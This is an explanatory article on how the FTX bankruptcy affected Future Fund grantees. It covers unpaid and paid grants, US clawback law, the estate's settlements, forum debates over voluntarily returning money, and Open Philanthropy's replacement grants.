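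Magnuson needed that decree to open a bank account for the foundation, finish the Future Fund's due diligence and receive the grant. The notary had already submitted the paperwork, but the fund collapsed before the decree arrived.

Magnuson's grant had been approved, but it was not certain, because he had signed no contract and the fund could in theory still have turned him down during due diligence. He had believed that he had funding for 2023, but after the collapse he wrote that the money hadn't really been committed. The fund usually approved regrants within 72 hours, but that was little help to him because his organisation did not legally exist yet.

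He had chosen the slower form because it gave the agency greater legitimacy. He did not mention its tax advantages. Forrest and Houben note that public-benefit foundations are exempt from the substitute inheritance tax that private foundations pay, and that they receive gifts and legacies on better tax terms, depending on the region.

A private foundation would have needed no decree, so the Future Fund might have paid him in September or October. He could then have hired two people, who might have left other jobs to join him. But the payment would have fallen within the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing, when payments are easiest to claw back. The foundation would have had to pay salaries with money that FTX's creditors might demand back, with no prospect of more from the fund.

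Magnuson thought he had "ultimately dodged a bullet" because he had neither signed a contract with an FTX entity nor received any of its money. He thought the money would have tainted his agency legally and morally, and said he would rather lose a year than build on what might be the proceeds of crime. He wrote this in the week of the bankruptcy, in a post asking other funders for support, so he had some reason to stress that the agency had no ties to FTX. Still, his judgement about the legal risk is sound, because although he lost a year's funding to the delay, he had nothing to repay.

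### What became of the agency

Someone who had worked with Magnuson during the pilot replied to his appeal and offered to speak to potential funders. Open Philanthropy gave the agency $30,000 for free technical support and software development. The grant is undated, but Magnuson named only the Infrastructure Fund as a past funder in November 2022, so it probably came later. It may have been part of Open Philanthropy's effort to help FTX grantees. Open Philanthropy says it lists many of the grants from that effort, including those to organisations, on separate pages, but it does not link this one to FTX.

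The size of the grant Magnuson had expected from the Future Fund is not public. Split between three people working full-time for a year, $30,000 would come to $10,000 each, so it can't have paid for the expansion he had planned. It could have supported one person for some months.

He stayed in Brussels or later returned there. Markus Amalthea Magnuson's Product Hunt page describes him as based in the city and using his technical skills to help nonprofits. It also lists *Slow Internet*, an illustrated text he launched in June 2024. His undated forum profile still lists him as the agency's founder and says he is looking for funding for several effective altruism organisations.

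It is unclear whether the foundation ever received its royal decree or employed anyone. The agency's website describes it as run by Magnuson, not hiring and "currently being incorporated", but this text may be out of date, since the latest event it mentions is the renewed funding of July 2022.

### The woman who moved home again

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a freelance researcher who had received Future Fund money herself, writes in a 2025 blog post, *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite*, that a woman she knew had quit her job and moved to another country, assuming that the FTX money would always be there. Van Nostrand mentions what it cost the woman to move back home and re-establish her life, which implies that she returned.

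The account is second-hand and only a few lines long. Van Nostrand does not give the woman's name, her field, either country or the size of the grant, so it is unclear whether she worked on AI safety. The example is part of an argument about which grantees should give money back. Van Nostrand thinks the cost of returning home should count as money already spent, although the woman might still owe something.

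Van Nostrand also calls the move "a stupid decision even absent the fraud". This criticism has some merit, because the fund had promised nobody a renewal, and a move that makes sense for three years of work can be a poor choice for six months. If moving abroad and back costs $8,000, for example, that is more than a quarter of a six-month grant of $30,000, the size of Murphy's, but only about 4% of the $180,000 that the same grant would bring in over three years if it kept being renewed.

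The Future Fund had encouraged people to leave ordinary jobs for its grants. Grantees who expected the money to last were making a guess that the fund's staff partly shared.

A reader of Van Nostrand's post argued that an individual who does the work a grant pays for gives something up, because they could have sold their labour to someone else. A charity that receives $500,000 for cancer research and spends it on cancer research gives up nothing comparable. Moving country or leaving a job for a grant seems to be a similar loss to the individual's lost labour. By this reasoning, a small grant to a person could do more damage when it went wrong than a much larger grant to an organisation.

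### Berkeley, Oxford and the Bahamas

No AI safety researcher appears to have published a first-person account of moving to Berkeley, Oxford or the Bahamas on Future Fund money and then being stranded when FTX collapsed. The closest entry on the fund's lists is the $28,500 grant for a summer of alignment research in Berkeley, which had presumably ended by November.

Researchers travelled to Berkeley for this kind of work. *Reflections on my 5 month AI alignment upskilling grant*, which describes a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, mentions a recent invitation to spend two months there with SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, working under the researcher Owain Evans. A stay with a fixed end is much less risky than an open-ended move, because the person can keep a home elsewhere and plan the return from the start.

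Before the Future Fund existed, FTX offered effective altruists fellowships in the Bahamas, where it had its headquarters, with housing for up to six months and a $10,000 subsidy. In the forum discussion *Can you say more about the motivation behind building an EA community*, one applicant worried that some people would travel there in January and discover after a week that they couldn't afford to stay. Anyone who arrived in January 2022 and stayed for six months would have left by July, well before FTX failed.

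Legal caution may partly explain the silence. *FTX-collapse-related resources*, a forum index, lists a post of 24 November 2022 on legal concerns about preserving documents and communicating. Magnuson, like Kettnaker, had received nothing and wrote under his own name. Van Nostrand, who had been paid, published her post only after the deadline for clawbacks had passed. If other grantees behaved the same way, the public record will include especially few people who had taken the money and moved.

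### Which costs could be recovered

Some of the costs of moving or leaving a job are refundable, while recovering others depends on the goodwill of a landlord or employer. The table shows what usually applies, but leases, visas and contracts vary widely.

| Cost | What the person might recover | What they would probably lose |
|---|---|---|
| Rent deposit | Most of it, if the lease allowed them to leave early | Rent for the remaining term, if it did not |
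| Visa or residence permit | The right to stay, if another job or income met the conditions | Application fees |
| Notice given to an employer | The old job, if it was still vacant and the employer agreed | Wages until they found work |
| Declined job offer | A fresh offer, if the employer still wanted them | The original start date and terms |
| Moving abroad | A little, from selling furniture | Transport in both directions |

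Lost wages could easily exceed a grantee's other losses. If a grantee had left a job paying $5,000 a month, took four months to find another, spent $4,000 on moving home and forfeited a $2,000 deposit, the total loss would be $26,000, including $20,000 in wages. If $10,000 of the grant was left, it would cover the move and the deposit, leaving $4,000 to live on for the four months. But FTX's creditors might ask for that money back after the grantee had spent it.

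Finding work quickly therefore mattered more than recovering a deposit. High Impact Professionals, a group within the movement, announced a job-matching service for affected grantees on 21 November, according to *FTX-collapse-related resources*. Someone in the position above would have saved $5,000 for each month sooner they found work. A foreigner whose permit depended on having a job might also have had a deadline for finding one.

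These losses were hard to report on the form Open Philanthropy used when it invited applications from affected grantees in *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* (2022). The form asked for the amount "committed but not received yet", and one applicant asked whether this meant money the fund had promised or the grantee's own obligations, such as salaries. Magnuson could have entered a year's budget under the first reading and perhaps nothing under the second. The woman who moved abroad might have had no unpaid grant to report, only the cost of going home. People who had moved would have needed the form's space for describing special circumstances.

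## Grantees who had been paid and feared having to repay

Magnuson lost a year's funding but had nothing to return. Grantees who had already been paid faced a possible clawback by the FTX estate (the bankrupt companies under court supervision), even if they had done nothing wrong. The estate's two main routes under US bankruptcy law were a preference claim over a payment made in the 90 days before the filing and a fraudulent-transfer claim over a payment made in the two years before it.

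Both kinds of claim cover the whole payment, and having spent the money on rent is not a defence. Someone who had been living on a $30,000 stipend since the summer could therefore have only a few thousand dollars left and face a demand for the full $30,000.

### Payments in the last 90 days

Preference claims are meant to stop a failing company from paying its favourite creditors at the expense of the others. If a company owes $100,000 each to a friend and a bank, it can't pay the friend in full and then file for bankruptcy. For FTX, the 90-day period began on 13 August 2022.

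Under the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 547* (2024), the estate has to prove five things:

- The payment went to a creditor or benefited one.
- It was for a debt that the company already owed.
- The company was insolvent at the time, which the law presumes for the last 90 days.
- The company paid within those 90 days, or within a year if the creditor was an insider.
- The creditor got more than they would have received in a liquidation without the payment.

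The second condition fits grants badly. The law firm Jones Walker explains that a payment made before someone provides a service is not for an existing debt, though it arguably is if a long-term contract already obliged the company to pay. A stipend paid up front looks like an advance payment. But if the grantee signed an agreement in July and received the money in September, the estate could argue that FTX was settling a debt from July.

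If the estate proved all five points, the grantee would have to prove a defence. One defence covers payments made in exchange for "new value", meaning money or money's worth given to the company, but research for the public benefit returned nothing to FTX. Another covers debts incurred and paid in the ordinary course of business. This was probably more promising because the Future Fund had made hundreds of grants, though a first-time grantee had no earlier dealings with it to cite.

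The law also exempts small payments, and from April 2022 the limit was $7,575. The exemption would have protected the smallest career-transition grant the fund reported ($1,450) and some of the students' summer grants, but not a typical research stipend.

### Payments in the last two years

The Future Fund had existed for only nine months, so every grant it had paid fell within the two-year period for fraudulent-transfer claims. Under section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the estate can bring such a claim if the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. It can also bring one without proving intent, if it shows that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" and was insolvent or in one of several similar kinds of trouble.

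A giver gets little or nothing of equivalent value in return for a gift, so a dispute over a grant would probably have depended on the state of FTX's finances when it paid. The presumption of insolvency applies only to preference claims, so for a grant paid in the spring, the estate would have needed evidence that the company was already in financial trouble by then.

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep the money to the extent that they gave the company value in return. Most grantees could presumably have shown good faith, but few had given FTX anything. There is also an exception for charitable gifts, but it only protects gifts from natural persons to qualifying charities and religious organisations. A grant from an FTX company to a researcher meets neither condition. One former lawyer told worried grantees that the exception looked "pretty solid", but withdrew the comment after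 reading the law more closely.

A signed grant agreement that bound FTX to pay might have helped a grantee resist a fraudulent-transfer claim, because paying off an existing debt counts as value under section 548. But the agreement would also have created the existing debt that a preference claim requires, so it was most useful to a grantee paid before 13 August. Even then, the estate could have challenged the agreement itself, because section 548 covers promises to pay as well as payments.

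### Why it mattered which entity had paid

The Future Fund paid grants through several entities. Some money came from the nonprofit FTX Foundation, also known as FTX Philanthropy, which did not file for bankruptcy. The fund could also use its board members' donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. Lawyers believed that other grantees had received money directly from bankrupt companies such as Alameda Research. Grantees could usually find the name of the entity that paid them in the grant agreement or bank transfer.

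If Alameda had paid the grant, the estate could claim the money directly from the grantee. If the foundation had paid it, the estate first had to show that it could undo the transfer to the foundation, and could then pursue the grantee as a later recipient. Later recipients can keep money that they took in good faith, in exchange for something of value, and without knowing that the original transfer could be undone.

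This rule protected employees much more than individual grantees. A researcher on the payroll of an organisation that FTX funded had exchanged labour for a salary, so the estate would have found it very hard to recover that salary. Someone doing the same research on a grant in their own name had no employer between them and FTX, and had to argue that their work counted as value.

The foundation's separate legal status was also weaker protection than it looked. In *FTX Examiners Initial Report* (2024), Robert Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations into FTX, cites an earlier finding that the foundation's grants came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the companies' own. The estate therefore had a strong argument that it could undo the first transfer.

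### Three grants of $30,000

Suppose three researchers each had a $30,000 grant from Alameda for six months of work. The first was paid on 15 June 2022 and the second on 15 September. The third had been approved but not paid. The amounts left are calculated as if the first two started work on the day they were paid and spent the money evenly.

| | Paid 15 June | Paid 15 September | Never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
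| Time before the filing | 149 days | 57 days | None |
| Preference claim | Too early, unless the grantee was an insider | Possible, if FTX already owed the money | No |
| Fraudulent-transfer claim | Possible, if FTX was already in financial trouble | Possible | No |
| Most the estate could demand, before interest | $30,000 | $30,000 | Nothing |
| Left on 11 November | About $5,600 | About $20,600 | Nothing |

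The September grantee was in more legal danger than the June grantee but could have repaid two-thirds of the grant at once. If a claim against the June grantee had succeeded, they would have had to find more than $24,000 from elsewhere.

The third researcher, like Kettnaker, had nothing to return. If this person had a binding agreement, they might have been an FTX creditor and could have filed a claim for the $30,000. But in November 2022, nobody knew whether anything would be left for creditors who had not been customers of the exchange.

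### The first requests for money

In December 2022, the estate announced a process for returning money voluntarily. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel, who posts online as Molly, warned in *Process for returning FTX funds announced* (2022) that grantees who used it needed a written release of claims. Without one, they could return the money and still face a second demand. She urged them to see a bankruptcy lawyer first. A commenter noted that the estate intended to charge interest only from the date it sued, so grantees could take time to think without owing more.

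On 5 February 2023, the estate asked people who had received payments from the bankrupt companies to return the money by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused. According to Howcroft, its statement did not specifically mention the Future Fund. A researcher whose money had come from the foundation could not easily tell whether the request applied to them.

At least one grantee, an anonymous US student described by Howcroft, was trying to return the money. The student had received more than $150,000, so could not assume the estate would consider the grant too small to pursue. The student could not comment on the process of returning it, and it is unclear how much the student still had or whether the estate eventually accepted the money.

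Mark Felger, a lawyer at the US firm Cozen O'Connor, told Howcroft that about a dozen people in Europe and the United States had contacted him after receiving between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand by April 2023. He said many would "sit tight for now" and that it was unclear how aggressively the estate would pursue smaller claims. Their experience is a poor guide to that of people with stipends, because someone who had received $20,000 was less likely to consult a bankruptcy lawyer or to interest the estate.

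### How the estate treated small recipients

In the 2024 forum post *FTX Examiner Report*, a member of Open Philanthropy's legal team wrote that they knew of many grantees with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters. The post does not specify how many of these grantees were individuals or what happened to them.

A letter did not mean a lawsuit would follow. According to Cleary, the estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations. They started with the largest and concluded that further action on the smallest would probably cost more than they could recover. Cleary does not give the minimum size for further action, and Open Philanthropy's legal team did not know it.

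The letters are consistent with the decision not to pursue the smallest donations, because a letter costs almost nothing and a lawsuit can cost thousands. If suing a grantee cost $20,000 and the estate had a 50% chance of winning, it would lose money on average by suing over a grant under $40,000. With an 80% chance, the threshold would drop to $25,000. These costs and odds are illustrative, but the fund's 119 grants under $50,000 averaged about $17,000, below both thresholds.

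The estate might also have been lenient with people who could not pay. A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* pointed to the bankruptcy that followed Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, where the trustee dropped or never brought 533 claims because of hardship. There is no public sign that the FTX estate adopted a similar programme.

The settlements on record are with organisations. Cleary reports that by the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, an average of roughly $1.4 million. Effective Ventures Foundation USA, an effective altruism charity, agreed to pay more than $22.5 million, according to Law360's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*.

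GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, got better terms. It had received $1.5 million of FTX's money through another nonprofit, the New Ventures Fund, and passed it on to charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that the two organisations each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 in May 2024, partly to protect the charities that had received the grants. It used its own unrestricted funds, whereas individual grantees seldom had other money to use.

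It is unclear whether any individuals settled on similar terms. CryptoSlate reported that in August 2023 the estate asked the court for permission to settle claims of up to $7 million without having each one approved. Under rules like these, a researcher could settle without a hearing and might attract no attention, so the lack of reported settlements is only weak evidence that there were none.

Lawsuits leave a clearer public record. Cleary describes two lawsuits over charitable money, one concerning $71 million that went to life sciences companies and the other against Bankman-Fried's parents. Neither was about a small research grant, and no individual grantee appears to have said publicly that the estate sued them over a stipend.

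The deadline for filing new claims was November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy. The estate was still settling with charities less than two weeks before the deadline. On 30 October, it asked the court to approve settlements with Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Evolve Bank worth about $21 million in total, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Reaches Settlements With Silicon Valley Charity, Evolve Bank* (2024).

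Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote afterwards, in *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, that the estate did not appear to have extended the deadline. She thought grantees should be safe if the estate had not filed a complaint against them and they had not signed an agreement to pause the limitations period. A demand letter alone did not pause it, and neither did negotiations about one.

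### Whether grants from after August 2022 had to go back

Some people on effective altruism forums have claimed that recipients had to return many of the donations FTX made after August 2022. This claim probably grew out of early legal warnings that anyone paid by a bankrupt company since about 11 August would probably be asked to repay. Grantees disagreed about how seriously to take the warnings. One had notes from a call with lawyers who thought preference claims were "very unlikely" to apply. The warnings and the lawyers' view are compatible, since the estate could easily ask for money that it had little chance of winning in court.

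The estate did ask for money back. Users of the prediction site Manifold bet on whether at least one person or organisation paid by a bankrupt company after 11 August would receive a demand letter by June 2025. The market, *Conditional on having received grant money*, resolved to yes, but its page doesn't identify any recipients, and a single letter would have been enough for that result.

Many organisations returned money, and some of it had been paid before August 2022, so the settlements do not support August as a dividing line. GiveWell had passed its grant on by May, well before the 90 days began, and still repaid part of it. Effective Ventures returned everything FTX had paid it in 2022, while the estate gave up its claim to payments from 2018 and 2019. Some individuals received letters, but no public case shows that any of them had to repay.

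### Two years of waiting

The uncertainty could strain grantees' finances even if the estate never contacted them. To be fully prepared for a repayment demand, they would have had to set aside the value of the whole grant, including the part they had already spent. One lawyer, whose husband had received a Future Fund grant more than 90 days before the bankruptcy, said the couple had stopped committing any more of the money. This made little difference to their finances, but a grantee with no other income who did the same might have had to stop working.

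One grantee suggested that another donor guarantee people's grants against clawbacks, and guessed that the guarantor would have a 10–30% chance of having to pay. The guarantor's expected loss on a $30,000 grant would then be $3,000 to $9,000, while a cautious grantee without a guarantee would have had to set aside the whole $30,000. The grantee later withdrew the idea after learning that most such claims end in a settlement. If the estate knew that a wealthy donor would pay, it would have less reason to accept a low offer.

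Legal advice could also use up much of a small grant. Ten hours with a lawyer at $400 an hour, for example, would cost $4,000, or 40% of a $10,000 student grant. The advice might still have been worth paying for if the grantee had received a letter or wanted a release, but a lawyer had less to do without a letter.

Some grantees owed tax on money they might have to repay. If a US grantee received $30,000 that counted as self-employment income for 2022, they would owe about $4,200 in Social Security and Medicare taxes on it. A commenter on *Process for returning FTX funds announced* warned, without being sure, that someone who repaid the grant in a later year might not get these taxes back. The estate announced its process for returning funds in December, which left grantees very little time to find a lawyer and return the money before the tax year ended.

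When the deadline for clawback claims passed, one grantee gave the entire grant to charities that GiveWell recommends and to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to people in poverty. The grantee wrote in a comment on *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* that the grant had probably been too small to be worth a clawback.

It was less clear when grantees outside the United States would be safe from claims. The estate could sue them in a US court, but might then have to ask a foreign court to enforce the judgment, which would be worthwhile only for larger sums. It could also try to use the foreign country's own law. Another commenter on the same post, a grantee in New Zealand, said they would not be totally certain until that country's six-year limit expired, which would be in 2028 if it runs from the date of a 2022 payment. They doubted that FTX's lawyers would hire New Zealand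 counsel to chase "a relatively meagre grant" and had decided not to worry about it.

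## A freelance researcher with grant money left over

Grantees whom the FTX estate had not sued by November 2024 could generally keep any grant money they had left. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, the freelance researcher who wrote about the woman who moved home again, decided to give hers away and explained why in *FTX, Golden Geese, and The Widow’s Mite*. Her project was not AI safety research, but she got her money through a regrantor, as many independent AI safety researchers did.

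### From two grants to a donation

In summer 2022, Van Nostrand received two grants totalling $33,000 to find or train research analysts who could do work like hers, or assistants to help them. She spent some of the money on her own salary and some on researchers she was trying out. When FTX failed, she had about 20% left, or roughly $6,600. She writes that she was outside the 90-day window, so the fund had presumably paid her before mid-August.

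She stopped the project as soon as she heard that FTX was in trouble and that grantees should stop spending. Then she waited for the estate to ask for its money. She received one email that was supposedly from the estate, but it looked like a possible scam, so she ignored it, and nobody followed up.

For a few months after the claims deadline passed, she did nothing. Everyone she knew was keeping their money. But she kept imagining having to justify keeping hers to a stranger, and none of her reasons seemed very good. She then spent months emailing the estate's address for voluntary returns and got no reply. Perhaps this was because the estate's lawyers had already decided that the smallest donations were not worth pursuing, or perhaps nobody was reading the emails.

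Van Nostrand's undated post is probably from September 2025. She gave the estate one more month to respond and said she would then donate the money to Feeding America, a US hunger charity. An update dated 17 October 2025 reads "donation sent". It doesn't name the recipient or the amount, though nothing suggests that she changed her plan.

### Why she thought the money wasn't hers

Van Nostrand compares a high-trust market economy to a goose that lays golden eggs. She argues that every theft poisons the goose a little, however good the thief's reasons, so theft should be rewarded as little as possible. Most thieves want the money for themselves, so taking it away removes the reward. But she thinks FTX's executives stole at least partly to pay for philanthropy. Their reward was the work that the grants paid for, so she concludes that grantees should not do any more of it with stolen money.

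She also believes that people should keep what they have earned. She had already spent about $26,400 on work the fund wanted, and giving that sum away would not undo the work. She counts money as spent if accepting the grant committed the person to spending it, including the cost of moving home and any tax still owed. FTX had told her that she didn't need to pay tax on her grants. She now considers this the clearest warning sign she received, and is ashamed that she dismissed it as the movement's usual messiness.

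Van Nostrand could have earned the remaining $6,600 by doing another project. She had a long list of ideas, and before the bankruptcy her regrantor had given her permission to use the money for anything reasonable. But this permission was so broad that FTX had already agreed to fund any project she chose, so she thought doing one would reward the theft.

Her first choice was to give the money to FTX's victims, although the estate already planned to repay most customers. According to LAist's *FTX says it will return money to most of its customers*, the estate owed creditors about $11.2 billion and expected to have at least $14.5 billion to distribute, enough to repay most of them with 9% interest. Van Nostrand argues that even a 120% payout would be based on what customers' cryptocurrency was worth when FTX went bankrupt. Fortune (2025) reported that bitcoin had since risen from $17,000 to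 $96,000. At 120%, a customer who had held one bitcoin would get $20,400, about a fifth of its new price. A customer who had held $17,000 in cash would get the same amount, so her argument is much stronger for people who had held cryptocurrency.

When the estate didn't answer, she looked for a way to prevent future thefts. She considered funding investigative journalism about cryptocurrency, but the one suitable journalist she found would not accept more than $5 a month. She then looked for a way to do good in an area FTX had not favoured. She ruled out AI safety and pandemic prevention, though she cares about both, because FTX had funded them. Feeding America worked on American poverty, in which FTX had shown no interest, and she knew nobody there who might benefit her in return.

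The donation mattered very little as compensation. Spread across $11.2 billion of claims, $6,600 would have come to less than a cent for every $10,000 owed. Her case therefore depends on deterring future fraud, but one donation would do little to deter it, since FTX still got about 80% of the work it had paid her for. A future fraudster would be deterred only if they expected most grantees to stop work when the fraud came to light, so her rule would work only if many people followed it.

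### What a worker gives up and a charity does not

The reader who compared Van Nostrand's work with a charity's spending on cancer research agreed with her rule, but thought it should be much more generous to individuals than to nonprofits. A charity that had lowered its standards to spend the extra money might be slightly worse off if it repaid the grant, whereas a researcher who repaid a salary would have worked for nothing.

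This reasoning gives Van Nostrand and the researchers she paid a strong claim to their salaries. It doesn't help her keep the unspent $6,600, because she had done no work for it.

The distinction is less clear for a charity that took on a project only because FTX was paying. To repay the grant, it might have to cut work it considered more important. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Funding from FTX* (2022) that the question was harder for organisations in this position. ARC found its own decision to return $1.25 million straightforward because most of the money was unspent and other supporters would make up the shortfall.

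### The debate in November 2022

Grantees had begun arguing about voluntary returns on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. That day, in *Under what conditions should FTX grantees voluntarily return their grants?*, sawyer (2022) asked whether people should ever return a grant they could legally keep. Because grantees would have a strong motive to find reasons for keeping the money, sawyer wanted to discuss the question before the facts were clear.

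One reply came from a grantee who had no job and was using the grant for rent and other living expenses. This person thought returning money would be very good in principle if it reached the people who were owed it, but said losing the income would be a big problem. Others were in a similar position. Open Philanthropy's managing counsel wrote in *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation* (2022) that some people needed to know whether they could pay their rent.

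Brad West, another participant, argued that grantees should keep the money unless the law required them to return it, because they would do far more good with it than the average FTX customer would. A user called Ruby objected that similar reasoning could lead someone to commit fraud. West replied that fraud destroys the trust communities depend on, while an innocent person who keeps a grant does not.

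Van Nostrand and West both value trust but disagree about what threatens it. She thinks the fraud partly succeeds if the work it funded continues. He doubts that a few worthwhile projects would tempt anyone to repeat a disaster that brought so much loss and blame.

A user called Jason put the defrauded customers first, arguing that if a thief steals a car and gives it to a friend, the friend can't keep it just because they would make better use of it than the owner. Jason applied this only to money that grantees had neither spent nor irrevocably committed, and only if FTX had been misusing customers' money when it made the grant. The second condition would probably not have helped Van Nostrand. Some forum users thought FTX had been honest until the cryptocurrency crash of May 2022, but her grants came after that.

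Geoffrey Miller asked how many transactions later FTX's money would still count as tainted, since grantees had used it to pay landlords and grocery shops. Jason replied that the number of transactions was irrelevant. He said a landlord who had provided a home in good faith could keep the rent because they had given fair value for it, whereas a grantee with unspent money had not yet given anything in return.

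Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, compared grantees to an electricity company that had supplied FTX. The company would not have to refund payments for electricity FTX had already used, and he thought grantees who had done their work should feel no more obliged to return their grants. He thought those who could no longer do the work might return some of the money, keeping enough for a month's job search, but only once they knew it would reach the customers FTX had harmed.

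Yudkowsky did accept one argument for repaying more, which was that people who might steal for a good cause should not expect the cause to benefit. But he thought a rich donor could repay the money instead of grantees who would suffer for it. A user called MichaelStJules also wanted large funders to pay, and suggested taking the money from their budgets for the causes FTX had favoured, so that fraud would not succeed in moving the movement's money towards those causes. Van Nostrand applied the same idea to her own $6,600 by choosing a charity outside FTX's interests.

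MichaelStJules added that repaying only what FTX had given might be too little to deter fraud, since some frauds are never discovered. If half are discovered, for example, a fraudster has an even chance of keeping the whole benefit for their cause, so the movement would have to repay twice the benefit in the discovered cases to cancel the expected gain. By this standard, returning the unspent fifth of a grant is far too little.

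People outside the movement were often harsher. One outsider on the forum first demanded that grantees return everything, then conceded that this was unrealistic for money they had already spent. A CoinDesk opinion piece (2023) described it as depressing that grantees were discussing how to set money aside rather than how to give it back.

### The risk of paying twice

Miller also pointed out that in November 2022 grantees had no obvious account to return money to, and that a voluntary payment might not protect them from a second demand.

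*The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks*, also written by an outsider, proposed that grantees set aside all their unspent money and tell FTX's new chief executive they had done so. A commenter warned that such a letter could be dangerous for an individual, because the estate might treat it as an admission that the whole grant belonged to FTX's creditors and then refuse to settle for the unspent part.

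Suppose a grantee had received $30,000, spent $20,000, and owed $4,000 in tax and $2,000 to a lawyer. Only $4,000 would be left for a settlement, but the estate could demand the full $30,000. Without the letter, it might have accepted the $4,000.

Yudkowsky told readers not to follow the proposal unless Open Philanthropy's lawyers recommended it. The author then agreed that people should not write such letters without advice, but still wanted the movement to cooperate with the bankruptcy proceedings.

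By the time Van Nostrand tried to return her money, the deadline for claims had passed and this danger had mostly gone. But by waiting, she may have lost the chance to repay FTX's customers, because the estate was asking for money back in early 2023 and might have answered her then. She could afford to leave $6,600 untouched for almost three years, which the grantee who was paying rent with FTX's money could not have done for even a few months.

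### The same $6,600 with and without savings

Two hypothetical grantees each had $6,600 unspent in November 2022 and needed $2,200 a month to live on. One had $22,000 in savings, and the other had no savings or other income. Giving up the grant money would have reduced the first grantee's reserves from 13 months of living expenses to ten, and the second's from three months to nothing. The table shows how the main positions apply to both.

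| Position | With savings | Without savings |
|---|---|---|
| West | Keep it unless the law requires repayment | The same |
| Jason | Return it if the grant came from stolen money | Keep only the minimum needed to avoid hardship |
| Yudkowsky | Keep it if the work can go ahead; otherwise perhaps return up to $4,400 | The same, but return less if it would cause hardship |
| MichaelStJules | Keep it, and let a large funder repay customers | The same |
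| Van Nostrand | Give it away | Keep it if giving it away would cause great hardship |

A user called Pagw thought people who had expected to live on a grant should be able to do so until they had arranged another income. Another, RavenclawPrefect, pointed out that a grantee who kept the money to avoid hardship might be leaving an FTX customer in hardship instead. RavenclawPrefect guessed that losing $10,000 in deposits would hurt a typical customer more than returning a $10,000 grant would hurt a typical grantee.

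Jason therefore wanted a narrow definition of hardship. A period of unemployment or a moderate fall in savings would not necessarily qualify. If the movement wanted grantees to have time to find another job in their field, Jason thought it should pay for that time itself. Suppose the grantee without savings could find some job within a month but needed three months to find one in AI safety. Jason would let them keep $2,200 at most, while Pagw's view could allow them the full $6,600.

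Savings can also make it harder to tell how much of a grant is left. If someone had $10,000 of their own, received a $30,000 grant and spent $30,000, the remaining $10,000 could be all grant money, all savings or a mixture. Splitting the spending in proportion would leave $7,500 of the grant unspent. A commenter on *The case for actively assisting FTX clawbacks* favoured a proportional split for organisations, but admitted that calculating it month by month could give a different answer.

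Van Nostrand was much closer to the grantee with savings. As a freelancer, she sometimes had several clients and sometimes none, so she kept a healthy reserve and was used to stopping projects. Dropping the FTX work was "just another Tuesday". She thinks any credit she deserves is for the earlier decisions that made it easy to give up the money. Her view runs against the biblical story in her title, in which a poor widow's tiny gift counts for more than the large gifts of the rich.

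She does not ask people to ruin their lives by returning a grant, but encourages those who can't afford to return it to consider what they could change to make ethical behaviour easier. That is reasonable advice for the future, but it would have been little use to a recent graduate in November 2022. Someone on a first six-month stipend may have had no chance to build up savings or find clients, which an established freelancer has had years to do.

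## Replacement grants for individuals after the collapse

A researcher without savings like Van Nostrand's might have needed a new grant within weeks of the collapse, for example if their six-month Future Fund grant ran out on 15 December 2022. The obvious places to apply were Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, but both raised their standards that winter because less money was available.

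### Open Philanthropy's emergency programme

In November, Open Philanthropy paused most new grants for AI safety, biosecurity and growing the effective altruism movement. Holden Karnofsky, its co-chief executive at the time, hoped the pause would last about a month while staff worked out how far to raise their standards. They would still consider urgent requests, particularly small ones that were very likely to pass.

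The FTX collapse was only part of the reason funding was scarce. Berger writes in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's assets lost almost half their value during 2022, so people who had lost FTX funding were turning to a funder that also had less money.

On 16 November, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in the same three fields. These included people still waiting for money the Future Fund had promised, and people who had received money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors or customers. Staff later said that any affected grantee in these fields could apply, even one with months of money left, so someone who had only lost a likely renewal could presumably apply too.

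Applying took little work. One applicant recalled that the form asked for material already sent to the Future Fund and had room for only a short description. But the Future Fund's approval did not guarantee a new grant. According to *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees*, staff would judge these requests by the same standard as any others, though they would give some weight to stability and continuity. They warned that a sizeable fraction of the requests might be rejected.

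Staff aimed to answer non-urgent requests within six weeks. For an application sent on 20 November, the target date was 1 January, more than two weeks after the hypothetical researcher's stipend ended. The researcher could have given an earlier deadline, but staff prioritized urgent applications only if they seemed very likely to succeed, so a borderline applicant might have had to wait longer.

Ajeya Cotra, who had only just started making grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *New roles on my team* that she was quickly working full-time on what she called bailout grants for the Future Fund's grantees. She returned to a more normal programme in late January 2023.

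By then the wider pause was over. Staff had set the new standard by ranking nearly all of Open Philanthropy's grants from the previous 18 months in these fields, along with some made by FTX-associated funders. Karnofsky estimated in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (30 January) that about 55% of Open Philanthropy's own grant money from that period would still have qualified. Because this is a share of money, not of grants, it may be a poor guide to an individual's chances. Karnofsky added that the other 45% had not been bad grants, and encouraged people to apply because strong applicants sometimes underestimated themselves.

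### What $753,162 could pay for

Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to support "career transition plans" for former Future Fund grantees, according to its grants database. This entry is the clearest record of help for individuals, but it does not include the grantees' names, how many there were or how much each received. Open Philanthropy last updated the amount in March 2024, 16 months after the collapse.

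The entry covers only the programme's grants meant to help individuals change career. Open Philanthropy lists other grants from the programme on separate pages, so someone who received money to finish a research project could be listed there.

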